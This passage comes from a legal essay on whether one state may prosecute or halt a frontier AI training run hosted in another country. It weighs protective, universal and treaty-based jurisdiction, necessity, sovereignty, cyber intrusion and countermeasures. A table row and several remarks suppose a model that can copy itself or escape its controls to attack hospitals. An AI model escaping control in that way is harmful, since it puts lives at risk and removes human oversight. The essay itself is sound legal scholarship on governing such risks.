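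Older legal writing contains a partial answer. The French commentator Garçon, discussing the wartime cases, argued that a subject of a hostile power commits no crime against French security by serving his own country within the customs of international law. By that reasoning, a rival state could not prosecute people for working in their own country's national laboratory. However, the same rule would protect the developer's staff who are citizens of the host state, if that state adopted the project as its own.

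Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because they are more dangerous than any present AI model and governments often aim them at particular countries. It is hard to find a state that has prosecuted foreign scientists merely for working on their own government's bombs. This suggests that states have not understood the protective principle as a general power over dangerous research in other countries. It does not prove that such a prosecution would be unlawful, since the restraint may only reflect immunity, deterrence or prudence.

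A state that stopped its own frontier training runs first would have less to fear from reciprocity, at least on AI. Other governments could still use the same reasoning to claim jurisdiction over coal-fired power stations or research on dangerous viruses.

### Resar's test applied

Resar's 2025 article proposes that a state would have to meet two requirements. The first is a link between the conduct and the state's essential interests. To test for this link, she would look mainly at whether many other states regulate the same conduct abroad to protect themselves, and at how they define it. She adapts this test from a trade dispute over Austrian import controls on penicillin, in which a review panel doubted the defence justification because other countries managed without such controls. If no such practice exists yet, as with a new technology, the state could rely on having negotiated its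 rule with other states, a close analogy to something states already regulate, or proof of effects at home.

The second requirement is a link between the person and the state. The link may be residence, property, business or past service, or an act with reasonably foreseeable effects in the state. Resar draws on cases such as *Joyce v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1946), in which British judges upheld the treason conviction of an American who had broadcast for Nazi Germany. He had obtained a British passport by fraud, and the judges held that he owed Britain allegiance while he kept it.

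| Facts | Link between training and essential interest | Link between person and state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, claim against the developer | Weak, since no other state appears to forbid such runs abroad | Strong, through its origin, its parent and the 20 staff | Fails |
| Running example, claim against a foreign engineer who has never visited | Weak | Very weak, unless disaster counts as foreseeable | Fails |
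| The developer trains the model to attack the regulating state's power grid | Strong, by analogy with terrorism | Strong, because that state is the target | Succeeds |
| Sixty states have agreed on the same limit and apply it abroad, but the host state has not | Strong | Strong for the developer, doubtful for the engineer | Succeeds against the developer |
| No agreement, but tests show that the model can escape its controls and attack hospitals in the regulating state | Moderate, from evidence of effects | Strong for the developer, moderate for an engineer who knew | Arguable |

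The running example fails on the first link even though the developer's personal connection could hardly be closer. That seems right as a check on abuse, but the first government to recognise a new danger will always lack state practice, and Resar's substitutes for it take time. A negotiation among sixty states would take years, whereas the run takes 100 days.

As the last row shows, evidence about a particular model could help a state acting alone. Unlike general warnings about AI, it would strengthen all three weak points in the state's case by making the effects foreseeable, the analogy with accepted crimes closer and the developer's knowledge easier to prove. A state that wanted to use the protective principle should therefore fund testing of foreign models long before it needs to prosecute anyone.

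Resar's test is a proposal that binds no court. Under the looser version that states use, the regulating state could assert protective jurisdiction in every row of the table. Other governments could refuse extradition and protest, but they would have no agreed standard for showing that the assertion was wrong.

### Self-defence and the plea of necessity

Bialostozky would make protective jurisdiction harder to claim. Under his proposal, as Resar describes it, such jurisdiction is normally unlawful, and a state may excuse it only by showing that its law is a proportionate response to a grave and imminent threat. Bialostozky modelled this on self-defence and on necessity, a plea by which a state admits breaking a rule but claims that an emergency left it no choice. Resar objects that governments can stretch "imminent" as easily as "essential", and that standards made for emergencies and war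 are poorly suited to everyday jurisdiction.

The history of the word supports her first objection. According to *Defending Imminence* (2004), the Bush administration argued that a state facing weapons of mass destruction could not fairly be required to wait, because it would be too late once an enemy had used them. The invasion of Iraq followed in 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons. Supporters of a halt would make nearly the same argument about a model that can copy itself. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), which is mainly about domestic criminal law, would drop the requirement where force is truly necessary. That is defensible in theory, but it relies even more on judging correctly that the threat is real, and that judgement was wrong in Iraq.

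Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out the plea of necessity. The regulating state would have to prove that its measure was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The measure must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state or of the international community. The state cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the rule it broke excludes the plea.

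**Imminent peril.** In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube that it feared would damage its water supply. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A 1 in 500 chance is far from certain. The International Law Commission's commentary is slightly less strict, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

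Hungary also lost because its action was not the only response available. The regulating state would have to explain why it could not negotiate, persuade the host state to isolate the run, or put pressure on the parent company. That would be easier to explain if the developer refused all access and the run had a week left.

Under the International Law Commission's rule, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger in a way that was substantial and not merely incidental. Buza, in an older article on necessity, likewise held that the state must not have provoked the danger. The regulating state's engineers designed the developer's chips, and its universities may have trained the developer's staff, but these contributions might be too incidental to bar the plea. Running a rival programme that pushed the developer to hurry might bar it.

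A successful plea of necessity would also give a state less than a basis of jurisdiction does. Necessity excuses a state only while the emergency lasts, and the state may still owe compensation. On the earlier figures, halting the run for 30 days would cost the developer $900 million. The plea concerns what one state owes another, so it would not clearly justify imprisoning an engineer. It could not excuse bombing the data centre, because the Commission's articles do not let necessity excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules, which include the ban on aggression.

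One of the few precedents is fairly close. In 1893 Russia temporarily banned sealing in an area of the high seas near its coast, shortly before the hunting season, because unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out the seals. It told Britain that the ban was a provisional response to absolute necessity. Like a halt order, the ban regulated foreigners outside the state's territory to prevent a harm that had not yet happened. But the hunting grounds had no host state, and Russia proposed an agreement with Britain at the same time.

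If the host state had itself broken international law, for instance by failing in its duty to prevent serious harm across borders, the regulating state might also be able to excuse its action as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses the wrongdoer to comply. *Jurisdictional Countermeasures* (Franchini, 2020) examines whether breaches of the rules on jurisdiction can qualify. The regulating state would have to prove the host state's breach, but not that disaster was imminent. It would also have to lift the measure once the host state complied, for example by imposing proper safeguards on a run that could then continue.

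## Universal jurisdiction by analogy

Universal jurisdiction is the only basis that would not depend on the regulating state's links to the project. If reckless development of catastrophic AI were a universal crime, the regulating state could prosecute all 200 of the developer's staff, including the 120 foreigners, and so could every other state. No treaty or customary rule makes such development a universal crime, so the regulating state would have to argue by analogy with crimes such as piracy and genocide.

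### Why any state may try a pirate

One explanation for universal jurisdiction over piracy is where it happens. Guillaume (2002), then president of the International Court of Justice, argues in *Separate Opinion of President Guillaume* that any state may seize and try pirates because they operate on the high seas, outside every state's territory. He says this power does not extend to slave traders or drug traffickers, although they use the high seas too. This exception is a problem for his explanation, because the lack of a local government would be an equally good reason to let every state try slave traders and drug traffickers.

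The other explanation is about harm. In the same case, the *Joint Separate Opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* (2002) treats as decisive that states saw piracy as damaging to the interests of all. It argues that war crimes and crimes against humanity are no less harmful because they happen on land.

If universal jurisdiction over piracy depends on where the crime happens, the analogy fails, because the developer's data centre is in a country with its own police and courts. The analogy is stronger if jurisdiction depends on harm, since a model that could kill people everywhere seems more dangerous than a pirate ship. But in the Arrest Warrant case, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal would confine universal jurisdiction to crimes that the international community regards as the most heinous, and many governments regard frontier training as an industry worth attracting.

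### Treaty duties to extradite or prosecute

Many treaties that seem to create universal jurisdiction depend on where the suspect is. The model is the 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking. If a suspected hijacker is found in a country that has joined the convention, that country must either extradite him or submit his case to its own prosecutors, even if the hijacking happened elsewhere and involved none of its citizens. Delegates adopted the rule by 34 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions. The British delegate said that his country did not normally treat a suspect's presence as enough for jurisdiction, but would do so here because hijacking was so grave.

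Higgins and colleagues call this "really an obligatory territorial jurisdiction over persons". A treaty requires its parties to exercise it, whereas universal jurisdiction is optional and open to any state.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 follows the same model. Its offences include possessing radioactive material with intent to kill. If someone commits that offence in one country and travels to another that has joined the convention, the second country must extradite or prosecute him. It has no duty to pursue him while he stays away.

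*Belgium v Senegal* (2012) shows how strong a treaty duty to prosecute or extradite can be. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990, and Belgium wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. The International Court of Justice held that Senegal had to submit his case to its prosecutors without further delay unless it extradited him. Belgium did not need to prove any injury of its own, because each party to the Convention against Torture owes this duty to all the others. The duty to prosecute covered only acts committed after the convention entered into force for Senegal in 1987. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

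### The Arrest Warrant case

The opinions by Higgins and colleagues and by Guillaume concern a warrant that a Belgian judge issued in April 2000 for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It accused him of inciting attacks on Tutsi residents of Kinshasa in speeches in 1998. He was neither Belgian nor in Belgium, and the judges treated the victims as foreigners too. In February 2002, the International Court of Justice ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant because serving foreign ministers have immunity. It did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction, so several judges gave their own views on that question.

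Guillaume thought Belgium had no jurisdiction. In his view, piracy is the only true case of universal jurisdiction, and the treaties add only a duty concerning suspects present in a state's territory. He warned that letting every state prosecute absent foreigners would risk "total judicial chaos".

Higgins and colleagues agreed that hardly any state had exercised pure universal jurisdiction, but they did not infer that it was unlawful, because states need not legislate as far as international law allows. As safeguards, they required that the prosecuting state first offer the case to the suspect's own state, that the prosecutor be independent of the government, and that there be special circumstances, such as a request from victims' relatives. Van den Wyngaert (2002), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert*, went further, arguing that Belgium might have breached comity but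 had not broken international law.

The more permissive judges relied partly on the *Lotus* dictum, although Higgins and colleagues called it the "high water mark of laissez-faire". Their safeguards would not suit a training run well, because the host state would decline a case over a run that its law allows, and there are no victims to request a prosecution.

Belgium and Spain have since narrowed their statutes. In 2003 complainants in Belgium accused former US president George H. W. Bush and other Americans of war crimes in the 1991 Gulf War. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, and Belgium repealed its law within two months. The replacement generally requires the suspect to be Belgian or living in Belgium, or the victim to be Belgian or to have lived there for at least three years.

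Spain's Constitutional Court held in 2005 that the country's universal jurisdiction statute required no link to Spain. Parliament began requiring one in 2009. In 2013, Spanish judges sought the arrest of former Chinese president Jiang Zemin over Tibet, and Parliament tightened the law again in 2014. Spanish courts can now generally try foreigners for crimes against humanity committed abroad only if they live in Spain, or are there and Spain has refused to extradite them.

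These changes are weak evidence that universal jurisdiction is unlawful, because they followed diplomatic pressure rather than a court ruling. They do suggest that a smaller state would face similar pressure if it charged a powerful state's engineers.

### Reckless training compared with existing crimes

The table compares five offences on three points that matter for a training run. Ecocide is still only a proposal as an international crime.

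| Offence | Must the offender intend harm? | Does a state's permission protect the offender? | Must harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Yes, normally violence, detention or plunder | Once, for privateers | No, knowingly serving on a pirate ship is enough |
| Genocide | Yes, intent to destroy a group | No | No, attempt and incitement are crimes |
| Nuclear material offences, 1980 convention | Not clearly; the act must be intentional | Yes, if it amounts to "lawful authority" | No, likely death or serious damage is enough |
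| Nuclear terrorism, 2005 convention | Yes, for the main offences | The treaty leaves out armed forces | No, possession with intent is enough |
| Ecocide, 2021 proposal | No | Not if the act is "wanton" | No |

All five crimes have a written definition, but reckless AI development does not. Guillaume objected that criminal courts may not reason by analogy. He cited a 1935 opinion against decrees in Nazi-governed Danzig that let judges punish acts no statute forbade if "sound popular feeling" condemned them. An analogy with piracy might therefore persuade diplomats to define a new crime, but could not support a conviction until they did. Existing compute thresholds do not supply a definition either. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but is below the one in the abandoned American framework, and neither made such a run a crime.

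The next difficulty is the developer's state of mind. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires that the accused either meant to cause a result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Knowing of a 1 in 500 chance falls far short of that. International law sometimes applies a lower standard, but to people already fighting a war. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and commanders can be liable for crimes by their troops that they should have known about.

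Scholars who want to criminalise threats to humanity disagree about whether the crime should require intent. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention on "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, which an ordinary developer would not commit. *Endangering humanity* (McKinnon 2017) proposes a crime of "postericide", which also covers reckless conduct if it is systematic and "fit to bring about near human extinction". That wording could cover a training run, and it sets no minimum probability of near extinction.

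The ecocide proposal falls between the two. An expert panel defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of "a substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage (Mackintosh 2021, *200 Words to Save the Planet*). "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Operating a smelter that was 95 per cent likely to poison a large region might qualify. A run probably would not, even on the advisers' estimate of a 1 in 500 chance of disaster. The developer could also argue that it honestly believed the chance was 1 in 5 million, unless its own tests contradicted that.

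For projects that the host state permits, the analogy with atrocities is stronger than the analogy with nuclear material. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal punished crimes against humanity whether or not they broke local law, because governments were among the main offenders. Mackintosh and colleagues (2021) explain in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* that the word "wanton" in the proposed definition of ecocide would likewise cover acts that are legal but reckless. In contrast, the 1980 convention on nuclear material punishes only acts "without lawful authority", so a reactor operator with a valid licence commits no offence by holding plutonium.

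The history of piracy supports the developer's position. For centuries, governments commissioned privateers, private ships that captured enemy merchant vessels in wartime. Privateers did much of what pirates did, but a valid commission generally protected them from being hanged as pirates. It took a treaty, the 1856 Declaration of Paris, to abolish privateering among the states that joined it. A host state's licence to train resembles a privateer's commission.

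The lack of harm so far is the least serious of the four problems, as the last column of the table shows. Human rights law also gives some support to early action. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in human rights law includes a duty to cooperate with other states against the AI threat and can justify a state's restrictions on AI development. That argument would help the regulating state defend its rules at home, but it does not obviously entitle the state to try foreigners for work done abroad.

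### Acting for everyone

In *Ryngaert's Selfless Intervention* (2021), a summary of his book, Ryngaert argues that universal jurisdiction covers too few offences, and arguably only criminal law, to deal with problems such as climate change. He proposes that states instead rely on territorial links to protect shared interests. Where a link is too weak to justify a law by itself, the law's contribution to a shared interest may make up the difference, preferably if an international agreement recognises that interest. His example is trade restrictions that serve the Paris climate agreement, which may be justified even though emissions affect the regulating state's territory only diffusely.

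In the running example, the regulating state has such links through the 20 employees on its territory and the parent company. Its common-interest argument is weaker. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They recognised a shared danger but did not agree to limit training. Ryngaert's argument would therefore support mandatory safety tests better than a ban. It would not help a state with no link at all, because he thinks some connection may still be necessary to keep territorial jurisdiction from becoming universal.

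The main objection is that powerful states would decide what the common interest is. Guillaume feared "the arbitrary for the benefit of the powerful", with states claiming to act for an "ill-defined 'international community'". An African Union document records the complaint that universal jurisdiction has been "selectively exercised against some States". The US Supreme Court similarly warned in *Empagran* against imposing American competition policy abroad in "an act of legal imperialism".

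Ryngaert accepts much of this. He expects states to act for the common interest only when it also suits them, often because a strict law at home drives business abroad, as happened when the developer left the regulating state. He also concedes that any resulting international rules are likely to reflect the preferences of the powerful states that moved first. To limit abuse, he would have the regulating state give affected foreigners a voice, recognise equivalent foreign rules and compensate those who lose. If the host state's safety inspections were as strict as the regulating state's, the condition on equivalent rules would probably rule out a halt.

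These conditions would make a unilateral rule fairer, but the regulating state would still judge for itself whether it had met them. A state with its own frontier developers also stands to gain commercially from stopping a foreign one. Ryngaert replies that too much restraint leaves shared problems unaddressed, since each state prefers that others bear the burden. That is a good reason to tolerate some unilateral regulation, but a much weaker reason to imprison foreigners for violating it.

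### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Public calls for a ban have grown, but none of the better-known proposals appears to make reckless AI development a crime that any state may try. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports on an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is reliably safe and has public support. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

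Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests that a treaty limiting AI development could borrow from the ICC, which acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, and whose members must help it gather evidence and arrest suspects. But he thinks it unlikely that states would put AI development under an international criminal court, and accepts that people may see a developer's breach as far less heinous than genocide. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers over systemic risks, so that prosecutors would not have to prove recklessness. This would be a change to criminal law in general and would not create an international crime.

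The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a full agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members may not develop superintelligence or let others within their jurisdiction work towards it. The draft provides for sanctions against development elsewhere and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that the agreement would limit training according to the amount of computation used and check compliance by tracking chips. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. A duty to extradite or prosecute would be a much milder way to enforce such limits than a military operation.

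### What a treaty would have to contain

The crime would have to be defined so that engineers know in advance whether they are committing it. A computation limit does this better than a word such as "reckless", and prosecutors would not have to prove the probability of disaster. But training methods improve, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. Under the 1961 drug convention, a UN commission can add substances to the controlled lists without a new treaty, and a similar procedure could be used to update the limit.

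The treaty would also have to specify whose permission counts. If it copied the phrase "without lawful authority" and accepted any government's licence, the host state could legalise the training run by licensing it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require either an international licence or common safety conditions for every national licence.

The treaty would then need the jurisdiction rules of the hijacking and nuclear conventions. These would require members to prosecute offences committed on their territory or by their nationals, and to extradite or prosecute any suspect they found. Because the ICC tries only individuals, the treaty should also make companies liable, as the 1999 convention on terrorist financing does. Government laboratories would be harder to cover, because foreign ministers would keep their immunity abroad while in office and states would probably demand an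 exemption for military programmes like the one in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

Amending the Rome Statute would achieve less than universal jurisdiction. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide in 2024. If members agreed, the amendment would give jurisdiction to the ICC rather than to every country's courts, and a member could exempt its territory and nationals by not accepting it. If an AI offence were added, the state hosting the project could exempt itself in the same way.

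A separate AI treaty would take years, and negotiators would have to start without an agreed definition. The UN's International Law Commission began work on a convention against crimes against humanity in 2014, although the Rome Statute had already defined those crimes in 1998. States were still preparing amendments in 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025) and plan to negotiate the final text in 2028 and 2029.

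A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so the host state could let the training run continue. The host state's citizens might still face trial if they travelled to a member state. In 1989 an American court convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, of hostage-taking under a statute that implemented the hostages convention, which Lebanon had not yet joined. Two of the hostages were American, though, so the court did not have to rely on the treaty alone. If sixty states joined an AI treaty, the developer's 120 foreign staff would risk arrest in any of them but could keep working at home.

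## The host state's sovereignty and the limits it sets

A host state that has joined no AI treaty can still rely on rules that already bind the regulating state. These rules give it strong grounds to object to foreign officials acting on its soil, but much weaker grounds to object to a foreign law that nobody enforces there.

### Inspecting, seizing and switching off

The ban on enforcing law in another state's territory covers collecting evidence as well as making arrests. In October 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters and killed dozens of sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. But the court also held that the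 sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. If the regulating state sent inspectors into the data centre to copy its logs without the host state's consent, it would likewise violate the host's sovereignty, even if the logs confirmed its fears. Consent removes the problem, which is why nuclear inspectors work under agreements with the states they visit.

Seizing people is equally unlawful. After Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation", but Israel still tried him. In *United States v Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the US Supreme Court let the trial of a Mexican doctor go ahead even though men hired by American agents had kidnapped him in Guadalajara. British courts have been less tolerant of such trials since a House of Lords decision in 1993. An abducted engineer might therefore still face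 trial in some countries, and the host state would be left with a claim against the regulating state.

Remote action is harder to classify. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. Russia later announced criminal charges against one of the agents. As Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains, governments disagree about when such an intrusion breaks international law:

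- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state is a breach.
- Most Western states, like the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions.
- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and relies on the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided a clear position.

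Shutting down the developer's machines would be a breach on either of the first two views, because the machines would stop working. Copying the weights would clearly be a breach only on the first view, but the *Tallinn Manual* treats law enforcement on foreign servers without consent as usurping a governmental function, so copying files for a prosecution might also be a breach on the second. Sabotage by corrupting the training data would be the hardest to prove, since the model might behave normally for months.

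Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest view, partly because governments now want to protect their own model weights from theft. That is plausible but unproven, because the states with the most capable cyber forces have not yet changed their positions. A regulating state with its own frontier developers would have reason to hesitate before claiming that breaking into foreign training computers is lawful.

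A state might instead order a company at home to switch off machines abroad. American courts have long issued comparable orders for evidence. In 1984 an appeals court upheld fines of more than $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with branches in the United States, over records it held in the Cayman Islands. Officials who issue a shutdown order act only at home, but the host state can fairly reply that the effect is the same as if a foreign inspector had switched the machines off. An order to stop supplying a cloud service seems defensible, but an order to use a hidden control to disable chips that a host-state company already owns is much closer to enforcement abroad.

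### When a law becomes coercion

The host state might also complain of unlawful intervention. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention must concern a matter that a state may decide freely, such as "the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system", and must use coercion. It found that the United States had met both conditions by arming and training the contra rebels. The Court did not regard American economic pressure as intervention, although the United States had ended aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo.

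A halt statute does not look like coercion by this standard, because it threatens a company and its staff and leaves the host state free to license whatever it likes. It would come closer to coercion if the regulating state used it to force a change in the host state's law, for example by charging the officials who issue training licences and offering to drop the charges if the licensing stops. A remote shutdown would be closer still, because it takes the decision away from the host state. Even under Britain's narrow approach, a shutdown might be unlawful, at least if the project mattered greatly to the host state's economy or defence.

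The condition about free choice favours the host state less than it seems to. A government may choose its industrial policy, but under international law it is not free to let private companies do serious damage in other countries. If the training run really threatens the regulating state, it is no longer wholly the host state's concern.

### When both states have a valid claim

Section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* was the most ambitious attempt at a rule for competing claims of jurisdiction. Under it, even a state with a recognised basis for jurisdiction could not regulate if doing so would be "unreasonable", and it listed eight factors for deciding that. The table applies them to the running example.

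| Factor | Running example | Which state it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Link to territory | All the machines are in the host state; 20 staff and a possible disaster link the run to the regulating state | Host state |
| Nationality and economic ties | A host-state company, but with a 60% parent and 80 citizens of the regulating state | Regulating state, slightly |
| Importance of the rule and how widely others share it | Perhaps vital to the regulating state, but other states do not halt such runs | Divided |
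| Justified expectations | The developer knew of the statute; its local suppliers relied on local law | Divided |
| Importance to the international system | Depends on the chance of disaster | Unclear |
| Consistency with international traditions | States rarely ban a foreign industry that its own government permits | Host state |
| Another state's interest in regulating | Very strong | Host state |
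| Likelihood of conflict | Low, unless the host state orders the run to continue | Regulating state |

The factors slightly favor the host state, but the section gave them no weights. A judge who believed the estimate of a 1 in 500 chance of killing 5 million people would probably decide the case on the fifth row. If both states could reasonably regulate and their laws conflicted, each had to compare their interests and defer if the other's was "clearly greater". Each state would make that comparison itself, so both could honestly conclude that the other should defer.

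The 2018 edition keeps reasonableness only as a way of interpreting American statutes. Section 405 lets a judge read limits into a statute out of "prescriptive comity". Ryngaert points out that the test has changed too, since interference with another country can now be reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest, even if the foreign interests are greater. The host state could have invoked the old section to accuse the regulating state of breaking international law. Under the new one, the developer can only ask a judge to read an unclear statute narrowly, and a legislature can rule out that reading by writing clearly.

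Even so, the drafters were probably right about customary international law. Ryngaert looked for decisions that treated reasonableness as an international duty and found two, a German merger ruling of 1982 and *Empagran*, and the drafters read *Empagran* as a case about interpreting statutes. In *Wood Pulp* the EU's Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests. Ryngaert would instead derive a limit from general principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abuse of rights. These would invalidate the worst statutes, such as one that halted foreign runs while exempting identical runs at home, but probably not an even-handed one.

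### Two views of how far territory still limits states

*Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch 2022) argues that few legal limits on extraterritorial jurisdiction remain in practice. In five cases of business regulation, it finds that states still invoke territory but accept very thin links to it. A state can regulate what a ship does elsewhere because the ship enters its port, or what a company does elsewhere because the company is present on its market. Many states can then claim jurisdiction over the same company, and in practice a few large economies write the rules.

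He does find one fairly firm limit. States seldom accept regulation of people and events with no concrete link to the regulating state, except for universal crimes. Beyond that he describes a spectrum, with states objecting more when a foreign law undoes one of their important policy decisions and less when it follows international standards or consultation, or requires little, as a reporting duty does. The regulating state in the running example has enough links to pass the firm limit, but a criminal ban on a run that the host state has approved lies near the contested end of the spectrum. A duty on the developer to report its safety tests would be much easier to defend. His cases all concern the regulation of business, and he does not claim that states would tolerate a foreign ban on a whole industry.

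Protests by states are a poor guide to the exact limit. When more than 20 states opposed the EU's charge for aviation emissions, most of their declarations called for multilateral talks and did not identify the rule of jurisdiction that the EU had broken. The complaint is often about self-government. In 2003 South Africa objected to lawsuits in New York over apartheid because foreign courts "bear no responsibility for the well-being of our country". Krisch, who shares this concern, considers comity inadequate because a foreign judge weighs the other country's interests from a distance. He thinks consultation also falls short because it lets the other country express its views but gives it no power over the decision.

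The self-determination argument, also raised against the protective principle, would turn this concern into a legal limit. Both UN human rights covenants of 1966 begin with the right of all peoples to determine their political status and pursue their own economic development. If that right includes choosing the laws that govern them, a state could not apply a norm to foreigners abroad, even with a genuine connection to them, unless their own people had accepted it, for instance by treaty or custom. The regulating state could still govern the 80 citizens, the parent company and anything sold on its market, but it could not bind the 120 foreign staff on the basis of effects or the protective principle until the host state's people had accepted a limit on training.

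This argument goes too far as a description of present law. When most states accepted the covenants, some were already applying competition law to foreign cartels, and many parties have since adopted effects jurisdiction themselves. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to read the accepted bases of jurisdiction narrowly. It also does not prevent the regulating state from holding the host state to the host state's own obligations.

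### What the host state owes other countries

Those obligations originated in a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state from the 1920s. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It also set operating limits for the smelter, the same one whose pollution of the Columbia River was later at issue in *Pakootas*. The tribunal could set those limits only because Canada and the United States had agreed to give it that power, and the United States did not impose any through its own legislation.

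In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment before industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had breached their treaty by failing to notify Argentina and negotiate in time, but that Argentina had not proved that the working mill polluted the river unlawfully. A precautionary approach, it held, did not reverse the burden of proof. The Court declared the procedural breach and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

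The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more demanding. The Court held that customary law requires states to use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies, and granting licences to explore for fossil fuels may be wrongful. Licensing a dangerous training run looks similar. However, the opinion concerns the environment and relies on a large body of agreed science, which AI risk lacks.

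*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* tries to fill that gap by first arguing that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible damage, now applies beyond the environment. It then argues that the right to life includes this principle. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 requires states to act against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies, and the European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. On this argument, every state must regulate AI developers on its territory, public or private.

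There is contrary authority on both steps. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The article cites *Billy v Australia* (2022) because the Committee considered a danger 10 to 15 years away, but the majority found no violation of the right to life. The host state's human rights duties may also not extend to the people at risk. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can owe such duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory, but the European Court refused in 2024 to let young Portuguese people bring climate claims against 32 other countries.

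If the argument succeeds anyway, the host state must have licensing, supervision and safety rules. A state that inspected the developer's laboratory and imposed safeguards would probably comply even if it allowed the run. The argument is strongest against a host state that attracted the developer by promising not to regulate it.

### What a breach would allow

If the host state breached a duty, the regulating state could demand that it stop and make amends. It could go to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and fewer than half of UN members have done so in general terms. The Court can order interim measures quickly. It took 28 days in South Africa's 2023 case against Israel and one day in *LaGrand* (1999), although Arizona still executed Walter LaGrand. Lack of proof is more likely than delay to be the obstacle. In 2001 Ireland asked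 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The Tribunal did not find the situation urgent enough and instead ordered the two countries to exchange information about the risks.

Lawyers also disagree about when a state breaches a duty of prevention. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the Court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. Applied to AI, that rule would give the regulating state a claim only after the disaster. But a state can breach its duties to assess a risk and notify those exposed even when no harm has occurred, as Uruguay did. The regulating state's best early claim would therefore be that the host state did not assess the run or share the results.

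A proven breach could justify countermeasures, such as suspending trade concessions or landing rights that the regulating state owes the host state. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the regulating state must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force. A remote pause might qualify as a countermeasure to a serious breach because the developer could restart from a checkpoint, although 10 idle days would cost it $300 million. Deleting every copy of the weights would be very hard to justify. If the regulating state were wrong about the breach, its own act would be unlawful.

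Countermeasures temporarily excuse a state from an obligation to the host state but, like the plea of necessity, do not create jurisdiction. They do not make the halt statute binding on the developer's engineers or justify convicting them, and they do not excuse the regulating state from its obligations to third countries whose citizens work there. A state that wants to prosecute still needs one of the recognised bases of jurisdiction. A state that only wants to refuse visas or stop selling chips usually needs neither a basis of jurisdiction nor a prior breach by the host state, provided that no treaty entitles the other side to the visas or chips.

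### Claims by investors

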